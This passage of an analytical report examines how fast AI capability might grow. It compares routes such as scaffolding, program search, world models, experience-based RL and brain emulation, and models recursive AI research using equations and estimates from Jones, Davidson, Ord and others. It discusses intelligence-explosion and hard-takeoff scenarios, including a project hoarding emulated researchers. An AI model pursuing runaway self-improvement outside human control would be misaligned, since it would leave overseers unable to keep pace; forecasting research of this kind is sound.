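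The timing of the acceleration also counts against attributing it to RL. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in its index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the faster growth of the horizons to around February or March 2024 and finds that several models without built-in reasoning fit the faster trend. The method could account for part of the early dating, because a fitted line that can bend but not jump has to bend upward before a sudden step to fit the points on both sides. That doesn't explain why the earlier models themselves were improving quickly.

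Over the same period, developers also let models write much longer answers, used more RL of every kind and kept improving their pretrained models. AI systems also did a growing share of the laboratories' own research. The data are good evidence of a speed-up in 2024, but RLVR probably accounts for only part of it.

### What each side draws from the results

Gradualists can point out that when developers added a powerful new training method to the leading AI systems, the systems moved a year or two ahead and then improved at a faster but fairly steady rate. Companies sold the early versions, and others soon copied them. DeepSeek-R1 surpassed o1-preview's score four months after o1-preview appeared. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leader on Epoch's index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the typical leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.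 This is strong evidence against the claim that one project would keep its advantage, at least while AI improves at this pace.

People who expect a hard takeoff can answer that the step was small because the models had already learned most of what they needed from human text. Byrnes regards RLVR as a thin layer on top of imitation, and does not count its gradual progress as evidence about a system whose abilities come mainly from RL. The experiments on small models support his description. The small share of R1-Zero's computation that went to RL also fits it, but developers have increased RL greatly since then. The 4% of tokens that Zhang and colleagues replaced is also a poor measure of RL's importance, because those few choices nearly doubled the length of the answers and changed much of what followed.

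RL may have worked so quickly because pretrained models already produced some correct answers for it to reinforce. Byrnes's system would need another way to reach its first successes, such as learning from its own predictions about the world, and we can't tell from RLVR how long that would take. RLVR does show that developers who start from human text can sell useful systems long before RL takes those systems far beyond what they learned from the text.

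## Routes to advanced AI that do not rest on reinforcement learning

Developers could try to get past the limits of human text without training a system by trial and error. They could write better programs around existing language models, use those models to search for new algorithms, or teach a system to predict the physical world. They might eventually copy a human brain into a computer. Brain emulation needs no training and offers the clearest case for a sudden jump.

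### Language models with surrounding programs

A scaffold is a program that manages a language model. It can split a task into steps, send each step to a fresh copy of the model, save notes, run code and have other copies check the results. The model's parameters stay the same, so the extra ability comes from tools and more computation per task.

Checking alone can help a lot. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 95% of the time would complete the whole task without a mistake in 36% of attempts. If a checker caught 80% of the wrong steps, never rejected a right one and gave the model one more try at each rejected step, each step would succeed 98.8% of the time and the whole task 79% of the time.

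Human data still limit this route, because the same model, trained on that data, proposes the steps and usually judges them. A good scaffold might let copies of a fairly competent model work together carefully for as long as a task requires, but adding copies won't help if none of them can recognize a better idea. In principle, there is no ceiling on what a scaffold can do, since it can include any program, such as a chess engine, but someone has to write that program.

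People who expect progress to come from scaffolding usually infer a gradual takeoff, with years of large economic effects before AI goes far beyond human ability. Scaffolds are easy to write and copy, and they work with models that companies already sell. Takeoff would be faster if models could write scaffolds that made them better at writing further scaffolds, but nobody knows how soon those gains would stop. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible paths to superintelligence, along with scaling, new paradigms and recursive improvement. It suggests that human-level AI might not bring a single transformative step. Current agents are a poor test of scaffolding by itself, because developers also train the models inside them using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

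### Program search guided by a language model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, uses a language model to improve computer programs. An engineer supplies a working program and an evaluator that runs and scores any version of it. The language model reads some of the best versions so far and proposes changes. The system scores the results and stores the promising ones for use in later prompts. This can continue for thousands of rounds without changing the model's parameters.

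AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm uses. Google also used it to schedule work in its data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It sped up part of the training of Google's Gemini models too, cutting their training time by 1%.

Human data influence what AlphaEvolve's model proposes, but the evaluator's scores determine which programs are kept, so the search can keep a program that no person would have written. In this respect AlphaEvolve resembles reinforcement learning, but it stores its gains in programs and leaves the model unchanged, so the model is no better prepared for the next problem. Like RLVR, it also needs a quick and reliable score, which most research lacks.

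Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's changes, so using it to speed up Gemini's training is a small case of recursive self-improvement. If every round cut training time by 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds, and later savings would probably be harder to find. A search for better learning algorithms could produce a much larger gain, but the system would have to train a model with each candidate to score it. If each test took an hour on one chip, a million tests would keep 1,000 chips busy for six weeks. The search is therefore more likely to bring a sudden jump if small, quick tests reliably predict what works at full scale.

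Search can also work without a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program that evolves short solutions to the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 test. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. The only human knowledge built into it was a set of hand-written pattern-matchers. The score is low, but the price shows how little computation a search can need when its designers have narrowed the possibilities well. Combining the program with a neural network worked better than using either alone.

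### LeCun's learned world models

Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, is among the researchers who regard language models as a dead end, as The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture* notes. He wants AI to learn how the world works mainly by watching it. In his design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network turns part of a video into a compact description and learns to predict the description of a hidden part, rather than every pixel. For example, the network should predict that a car approaching a junction will slow down, but it can ignore exactly how the leaves behind the car move.

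The system uses its learned model to plan, as in model-based RL, and chooses the actions it predicts will bring it closest to its goal. LeCun would keep trial and error to a minimum because it is slow and expensive in the physical world. Engineers would write the basic goals, and most of the system's knowledge would come from observation. It would therefore not be limited to what people have written, though the available camera recordings might limit it.

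Meta tested the idea in June 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. The model controlled robot arms in laboratories that were new to it, and they picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65–80% of attempts. But these tasks last seconds, and the researchers guided the longer ones with pictures of intermediate goals, so the results provide little evidence about whether such a model could plan months of research. LeCun has since left Meta to develop world models at his own company.

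He expects gradual progress and has said that human-level AI will not arrive as a single event. The design does not guarantee this. If planning over long periods suddenly began to work, it might help with many tasks at once, much as Byrnes expects of his brain-like system. The better argument for gradual progress is that robots and video systems are useful even while their world models are weak, so companies have a reason to improve and sell them step by step.

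### The case that experience and reward are indispensable

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI needs a source of data that improves as the system does. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning. They say the best human data will soon run out, and a stronger system will quickly outgrow any fixed method of generating more. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that began with about 100,000 human proofs in a formal language. It then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

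Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from an action's consequences. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it can only reward recipes that already look good, whereas someone who eats the cake can report that an odd recipe works. They make the same point about physics. A system that had learned to reason from people 300 years ago might have thought in Newtonian terms, and it would have needed experiments to get further.

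This argument strongly supports learning from real-world feedback, but it supports reinforcement learning in particular less strongly. AlphaEvolve gets such feedback from its evaluator without training the model, and a world model gets it whenever a prediction fails. But those systems still need a score or a goal, so their designers must still define success. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier RL systems mastered games and simulations but did not progress to open-ended problems. They hope agents can do so by learning continuously for months or years from signals such as exam results or the measured strength of a material.

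Their argument does not imply a hard takeoff. They write that waiting for real-world results may act as a "natural brake" on self-improvement, since even a drug that AI helped to design needs trials. The brake is much weaker for research done entirely on computers.

Both men have since founded companies. Silver left DeepMind for Ineffable Intelligence, a London company registered in November 2025. He considers language models fundamentally limited, though some of his former colleagues still expect a lot of further progress from them (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*). *Quem é David Silver* (Exame, 2026) reports that he raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, without an established product, to build a "superlearner" modelled on AlphaZero. The company will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google Cloud (Computer Weekly, *Ineffable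 Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, 2026). In September it gave six senior recruits the title of cofounder (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, 2026). With this much money and attention, the company does not fit Byrnes's picture of an obscure project.

Sutton founded Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. In 2025, he and Silver had written that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a sufficient foundation. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, he now calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and says it needs fundamentally new ideas. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, he and Javed think the world is too large for any model to learn in advance, so they intend their agents to learn as they go, without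 storing data. On Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they call training on synthetic data "a big mistake".

Their long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts. A 100-megawatt data centre could then power five million agents. Success could therefore cause the number of agents to jump suddenly if they ran on existing chips, or to grow more gradually if they needed a new kind of chip that was not yet mass-produced.

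### Whole brain emulation

To emulate a brain, engineers would scan a person's brain in fine detail, work out how its cells behave and simulate the whole brain. A successful emulation would have that person's knowledge and skills from the start. The simulated brain might well use something like reinforcement learning, as biological brains seem to, but nobody would have to design that process or train the system.

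The ability of the person scanned, rather than human text, would limit a brain emulation, at least at first. The hardware requirement is very uncertain. In a 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated it at about 10^18 operations a second for a simple model of each neuron and 10^22 for a detailed electrical one, or 1,000 and 10 million chips running at 10^15 operations a second each. Scanning is far from ready. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many.

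The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky included two opposed accounts of what would follow from brain emulation, one by Hanson and the other by Shulman. Hanson expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead, since he could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain. He expected the leader to cut costs by several orders of magnitude fairly easily, then find further savings much harder. It would start selling emulations when they became cheaper than skilled workers, but regulators and customers might take months or years to accept them. Hanson expected the economy to settle into a new, faster rate of growth, with no single project ruling the world.

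Shulman thought the leader would put its emulations to work on improving emulation. Copies of its best engineers would cost less than human staff, and they could run fast while they learned a new subject and then multiply. He described the process with three quantities: s is the research done so far, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate

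$$\frac{ds}{dt}=h\,e(s).$$

Better software raises e, which speeds up the research that improves the software. Shulman argued that a tenfold increase in h, beyond the level needed for steady growth, would cause an immediate explosion. The equation implies only that each stage of improvement, including any slowdown, would happen ten times faster. If a project needed ten years to reach some level of efficiency, a government that gave it 1,000 times as much hardware could cut that to under four days. This assumes that 1,000 researchers can do in a day what one does in 1,000 days, which is rarely true of people. Emulations could partly avoid this problem by running faster, but they would still have to wait for laboratory experiments.

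Hanson and Shulman also disagreed about whether the leading project would keep its emulations to itself. Hanson pointed out that using an emulated engineer for internal research costs the project what it could earn by renting that engineer out. Shulman replied that while only one project knew the design, its research would bring a far higher return than anyone else's, and that selling early would risk revealing the design. He also expected governments to seize such a project and give it a large share of the country's computers. Hanson is right about the lost income, but that does not show that selling early would earn more than keeping a monopoly worth trillions. Yudkowsky added that anyone who understood an emulation well enough to make it 1,000 times cheaper could probably improve the mind as well.

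### How unused hardware could cause a jump

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined the claim that cheap computers as powerful as a brain would soon lead to human-level AI. Progress might instead depend on rare ideas and slow experiments. As evidence, *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) noted that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 without a comparable gain in machine intelligence.

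They concluded that an early breakthrough would be gentler than a late one. Suppose the computing power that a fixed budget buys doubles every two years, and that one emulation would use a leading project's entire budget in 2040. If the software is ready that year, the project can run one emulation, and the number grows only as chips improve. But if scientists do not understand neurons well enough until 2060, the same budget will buy 1,024 copies on the first day, or fewer copies that run faster. The software might also be ready before the hardware to run it is cheap, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes as the alternative to an overhang.

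A jump of this kind can happen without reinforcement learning or an AI that improves itself, as long as the last missing piece is knowledge and everything else is already plentiful. Sandberg noted that emulation carries this risk if neuroscience is the bottleneck. He preferred to speed up scanning and neuroscience so that hardware would be the last missing piece.

One reply is that weaker emulations would come first. Researchers would presumably emulate insects and mice before people, and models of single brain regions might be useful or help other AI research. These steps would give warning and attract competitors. They would do less to make the economic effects gradual, because an emulated mouse could not do engineering and a slightly faulty human emulation might be too confused to work. Emulation is therefore one of the harder cases for Christiano's claim that a slightly worse version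 is almost as useful.

Rising hardware prices could also slow the change. If an emulated engineer earns $100 an hour and the necessary chips rent for $5, everyone with access to the software will want more chips, which would push up the rent. A project that spends $1 million an hour can run 200,000 engineers at $5 each, but only 12,500 at $80. Chip owners would take much of the profit, and further growth would have to wait for new factories. This is a good reason to expect the wider economy to change more slowly than the technology. Higher prices would do less to slow a government or company that already owns the chips, since it could run the copies at once and forgo the rent.

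| Route | Source of ability | Limit from human data | Computing power | Takeoff that supporters or critics infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models with surrounding programs | Human text, tools and checking | Strong unless tools supply new information | More for each task | Usually gradual |
| Program search | Model proposals and an evaluator | Weak where scoring is reliable | Low to very high, depending on the cost of each test | Small gains so far; faster if cheap tests find better learning algorithms |
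| Learned world models | Video, other observations and planning | Little from text; recordings matter | Large for training, plus planning before each action | Gradual, according to LeCun |
| Experience and reward | The system's own actions and their results | Weak in principle | Disputed: Silver is buying the newest chips, Sutton aims at 20 watts | Rapid gains, with a brake from physical experiments |
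| Brain emulation | A scanned human brain | The scanned person's ability, at first | Perhaps 10^18 to 10^22 operations a second per copy | Shared growth for Hanson; an explosion for Shulman if hardware is plentiful |

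## How fast capability grows once AI does AI research

Shulman's equation for emulated researchers describes a loop in which research improves software and better software runs more researchers. Models of AI research have the same structure. The simplest is

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=kA^r,$$

where A is AI capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows, and k sets the initial pace. The exponent r determines how much each gain in capability speeds up further gains. When r is above 1, getting smarter speeds up the work more than running out of easy ideas slows it down.

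Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling always takes six months.

| r | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 8.5, 12, 17 | 37 years | Each doubling takes longer |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 20 months | Infinite after 20.5 months |
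| 2 | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | Just under 12 months | Infinite after 12 months |

When r is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Mathematicians call the end of that time a singularity. Researchers who use these models expect some physical or practical limit to stop capability from becoming infinite, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that growth could follow such a curve closely through many factors of ten before it reached the limit.

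### The research equation with AI labour

The exponent can be derived from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}.$$

L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work or waiting for each other. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises output by only 52%. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is 0.4, then after A doubles, the same researchers make progress at a percentage rate 24% lower.

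With a fixed number of human researchers, A has an exponent of 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential. AI labour changes this. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that twice the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If C is the computing power that runs them, then L = CA, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta (CA)^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}=\delta C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

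If C stays constant, this is the simple model with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when λ is greater than β, that is, when the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of the work. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15% longer.

Ord calls this a "labour explosion" because the equation describes more AI researchers rather than smarter ones. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. But the equation is also optimistic, because L = CA assumes that AI already does all the research. If people still had to do 5% of the work, they could put all their effort into that part, 20 times as much as before, so research could go at most about 20 times faster until AI learned to do that part too.

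### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate whether λ exceeds β from the history of software, before AI takes over the research. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Their measure is the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research ever done on it doubles. They call this number r, which is also the symbol for the exponent in the growth equation, so this report uses R for theirs. In Jones's model, with steadily growing research effort, R equals λ/β. R and the exponent both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but their values usually differ. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and R is 1.5.

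They illustrate the threshold with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, after which the same hardware can run two copies. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the first three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second takes three papers and the third takes 4.5, they last 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and if that pattern continued forever, all the doublings together would take eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates as long as each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before.

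Most of the estimates Eth and Davidson use come from Epoch AI. For image recognition, Epoch compared the falling amount of computation needed to train a system with the number of people publishing on the subject. Efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Eth and Davidson's own estimate, for algorithms in general, is much rougher. They divide a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

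| Field | Central estimate of R |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8–2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimization | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

These figures leave out techniques applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding, and most of the gains from systems doing things their predecessors could not. Eth and Davidson think that including each of these might double R, which raises their best guess to about 1 to 4. But the past gains came while researchers had ever more computing power for experiments. To estimate R with hardware held constant, they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2. On that basis, they estimate a 30% to 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation.

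The evidence that R is near or above 1 is stronger than the evidence for any particular value. The image-recognition range includes values below 1, a count of authors is a crude measure of research effort, and the doublings to account for omitted progress are guesses. The study by Gundlach and colleagues gives another reason for caution: if much of the gain from the transformer appears only in larger models, efficiency measured while models were growing overstates what researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

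Newer estimates are in a similar range. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Ho and Whitfill obtained central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If returns stayed at these levels and nothing else, such as computing power, data or training time, caused delays, fully automated research would reach ten times today's pace within about 18 months, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues describe the uncertainty as substantial.

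Progress can be fast at first even if R is below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that full automation cuts the doubling time of software to one month. If R is 0.7, later doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months. If R is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The initial jump in research labour therefore strongly affects progress in the first year, and R has a larger effect later.

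### Whether research labour can replace computing power

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. A fixed stock of chips might not hold back a million more researchers much if they could get the same results from fewer experiments, but most of them would be waiting for chips if every important idea needs a large experiment. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used the spending of four AI companies to try to find out which case is closer to the truth.

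They replace labour in the research equation with a combination of research computing power K and labour L:

$$F(K,L)=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

F is effective research effort and γ is the weight of computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ). The table shows the effect of multiplying labour by 1,000 while keeping the same chips, with both inputs starting at 1 and having equal weight.

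| σ | Increase in research effort | Condition for unlimited acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 times | λ greater than β |
| 1 | 32 times | (1 − γ)λ greater than β |
| 0.5 | 2 times | β below zero |

The last condition would mean that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

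To estimate σ, they assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and chips. When chips become cheaper relative to staff, a company should use more computing power per employee, and σ measures how strongly it responds. Their equation is

$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right)=\sigma\ln\left(\frac{w}{p}\right)+\text{constant},$$

where H is the number of employees, w is their wage and p is the price of computing power. They fitted it to 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The result was 2.58, which means that labour can replace computing power fairly easily.

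The second version counts experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power. Chips became much cheaper over the decade, but the largest models grew so fast that one experiment at that scale became more expensive. Companies did not respond by replacing them with staff, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional labour is useless without more experiments.

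The data can't establish which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always one-third of training computing power, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of possible frontier experiments the same every year, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they changed how they calculated chip prices.

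An elasticity of 0.89 is below the threshold, so unlimited acceleration would require ideas to get easier to find, but the practical effect may be small. With equal weights, 1,000 times more labour would still raise research effort about 16-fold, and adding even more labour could raise it up to roughly 300-fold. A bottleneck that prevents infinite growth can therefore still allow a very large acceleration, although an elasticity near zero would allow almost none.

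The two versions differ largely over whether small experiments predict what works in large systems. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to extend such predictions, catch mistakes before an experiment starts and stop unpromising runs early. More efficient software also reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size. But if research on a better model requires ever larger test systems, the extra computing power they use may cancel that saving. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and think that only more data from AI companies will settle the question.

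### Davidson's 2023 model and its successors

Tom Davidson built an earlier model of the whole takeoff while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on AI risk. In his January 2023 report, he measured AI progress by effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of the world's economic tasks, weighted by their share of output in 2022, and AI that could do all of them.

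The slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* estimate the length of the transition by dividing the extra effective compute needed by its yearly growth. Davidson's median guess was that the second system would need about 3.5 factors of ten more effective compute than the first. He expected effective compute to grow by about 1.3 factors of ten a year during the transition, up from 1 a year in the previous decade, as AI sped up work on chips and algorithms. Dividing 3.5 by 1.3 gives roughly three years. His aggressive estimate was half a year, and his conservative estimate was 16 years.

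Davidson thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take between one and 12 months. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a calculation behind this estimate. If 20,000 good researchers double the quality of AI software in two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson supposed that it would take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years, by the time human-level AI arrived. A tenth of the chips that trained such an AI could then run 100 million copies of it to do software research. The copies would finish in about two weeks if they divided the work perfectly, but Davidson put the first doubling at about a month.

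Davidson's full model included bottlenecks. He set its substitution parameter at −0.5, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.67, so labour could not easily replace everything else. His forecast was fast because spending, chips and algorithms all improved together.

The model is now mainly of historical interest. It assumed that investors would "wake up" to AI around 2034, which already seemed much too late to Alexander when he reviewed the report in 2023. It also left out training data and environments, and assumed that capability rises continuously with effective compute. Byrnes's scenario contradicts the last assumption, since a new learning method could need far less computing power than the one it replaces.

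In later work, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (*Three types of intelligence explosion*) consider feedback through hardware as well as software, while Davidson and Houlden (*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, 2025) consider only software, after AI has automated AI research and with computing power held constant. Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity between labour and computing power at 1 and give labour a weight of α, so R becomes λα/β. If α is 0.5, the earlier example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4 has an R of 0.75 instead of 1.5, and progress slows down instead of accelerating.

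Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. R had a median of 1.2 and ranged from 0.4 to 3.6. The initial speedup in software progress had a median of 8 and ranged from 2 to 32. They assumed that software could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before reaching its limits, and they steadily reduced R as software approached those limits. They then compared progress in the first year or less after automation with recent progress from software and hardware combined.

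| Progress at the recent pace | Probability within a year | Probability within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

They estimate that effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a 1,000-fold gain. On Greenblatt's rough figures, that would mean 27 times as many copies of the AI, running about twice as fast, with ability 3.6 standard deviations higher. If the AI already matched leading human researchers at the start, this would be a hard takeoff in capability, although the world outside the laboratory could still change more slowly.

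Davidson and Houlden call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation". Its weakest input is the distance to the limits of software, which comes largely from people's guesses about how far algorithms could surpass the brain's efficiency. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of the two accepted that the range for this distance should be much wider and that very dramatic explosions should get more probability. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for forecasting. In Davidson and Houlden's rough comparison, it gives about a 20% chance of a faster explosion than the median forecast in *AI 2027*.

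### Generation time

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, as if every small improvement immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, an AI system has to design, train and test a successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. His main result is that capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time approaches zero quickly enough.

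Suppose each generation of AI doubles capability, the first takes six months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The generations then last 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months and so on, and together they take less than 12 months, however many there are. If instead no generation can take less than a month, the fourth and every later one takes a month, so capability doubles monthly from then on.

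| Generation | Capability | Finished, no minimum | Finished, one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| 2 | 4 | Month 9 | Month 9 |
| 3 | 8 | Month 10.5 | Month 10.5 |
| 4 | 16 | Month 11.25 | Month 11.5 |
| 5 | 32 | Month 11.6 | Month 12.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | Month 11.99 | Month 17.5 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | Month 12, less about 30 seconds | Month 27.5 |

The two cases are almost identical for the first 11 months. Without a minimum, the twentieth generation lasts about 30 seconds, and capability becomes infinite at month 12. With the minimum, growth settles at one doubling a month. This is ordinary exponential growth, but at about 4,000-fold a year, it would leave little time to react.

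Larger gains per generation can't produce a singularity, where capability becomes infinite in a finite time, unless generations also get shorter. If every generation takes six months and squares capability, a system that starts at 2 goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in two years. Its capability grows faster than any exponential but is finite on every date. If each generation instead adds only one point but takes half as long as the last, the system reaches a singularity. Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one.

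Whether shortening generations lead to a singularity also depends on how quickly they shorten. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the times approach zero but their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If it takes 1/2ⁿ years, infinitely many generations fit into one year. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a similar case in 1985, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Real chip factories can't be rebuilt in seconds, so the doubling times would stop halving before then.

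Continuous equations can also produce growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't become infinite in a finite time. In dA/dt = A log A, for example, the logarithm of A grows exponentially. Ord thinks this could happen if the number of AI researchers rises with A and each benefits slightly from having more colleagues. Such cases are rare among continuous equations, but they are the normal form of faster-than-exponential growth when each generation takes a fixed time.

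The picture Ord finds most plausible has four phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. It then accelerates as AI shortens the time each new generation of AI takes, settles into a faster exponential once that time can't get any shorter, and finally levels off near some limit. He warns that no one can tell from measurements during the second phase how it will end. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third would look like the approach to a singularity, but the same figures fit growth that never becomes infinite.

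Generation time is therefore one of the most useful things to measure, and Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report it, especially for pretraining and RLVR. The absence of a singularity also matters less than it might seem because, as Ord says, AI that made research ten times faster would deliver a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

### How the training method affects the speed

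None of these growth equations has a term for the training method. The method could still affect growth by changing how long training runs take, how much experiments cost and how long rewards take to arrive. The sources discuss all three, but the following comparison of training methods is an inference from how the methods work.

Training runs for the leading models can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If people spend six months on research for each new model and three on training it, AI that did the research instantly would cut the time per model from nine months to three. To cut it further, developers would have to speed up the training itself. Eth and Davidson give the example of better algorithms making training 30 times more efficient. Developers could then finish a run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful system.

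If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 75% as long as the one before, all the runs together take eight months. At 90%, they take 20 months. But developers can't use the same efficiency gains both to shorten runs and to increase capability, so shortening each generation may lower R. Eth and Davidson report Davidson's estimate that retraining would make the time between full automation and strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long. This is a serious delay, but they think it is probably not a complete obstacle.

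The gain per generation matters as much as the minimum time each generation takes. With a three-month minimum and one doubling per generation, capability could grow 16-fold a year, not far from the recent tenfold annual growth in effective compute. With a tenfold gain per generation, it could grow 10,000-fold a year. A takeoff within a year is therefore possible even with long pretraining runs, but a takeoff within days would require improvements that don't depend on them.

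Pretraining also depends on internet text, which AI research doesn't automatically increase. Chan and colleagues report that the supply will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. If the ceiling claim is right, making better use of the same text brings shrinking gains, so β in the growth equation would rise.

RLVR can partly avoid both problems. Developers can apply it repeatedly to an existing model without another pretraining run, and the model generates its own attempts. For tasks that a computer can check in seconds, this could greatly shorten the generation time. But Khatri and colleagues found that the gains from each RL run level off at a ceiling that depends partly on the model. Ord expects short loops of this kind to run out of improvements quickly if the rest of the system stays the same. A hard takeoff based on RLVR would therefore require new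 models or methods often enough to keep raising the ceiling.

Each generation of AI will probably take longer to train if its rewards come from the physical world. A coding agent may learn within minutes whether its program works, but a system that learns biology from experiments has to wait for cells to grow. Even in AI research, some rewards would arrive only after a large training run. When training takes thousands of successive steps, as R1-Zero's did, even short waits add up. The kind of reinforcement learning best suited to going beyond human knowledge may therefore be among the slowest, unless the system can learn from simulations or from very few trials.

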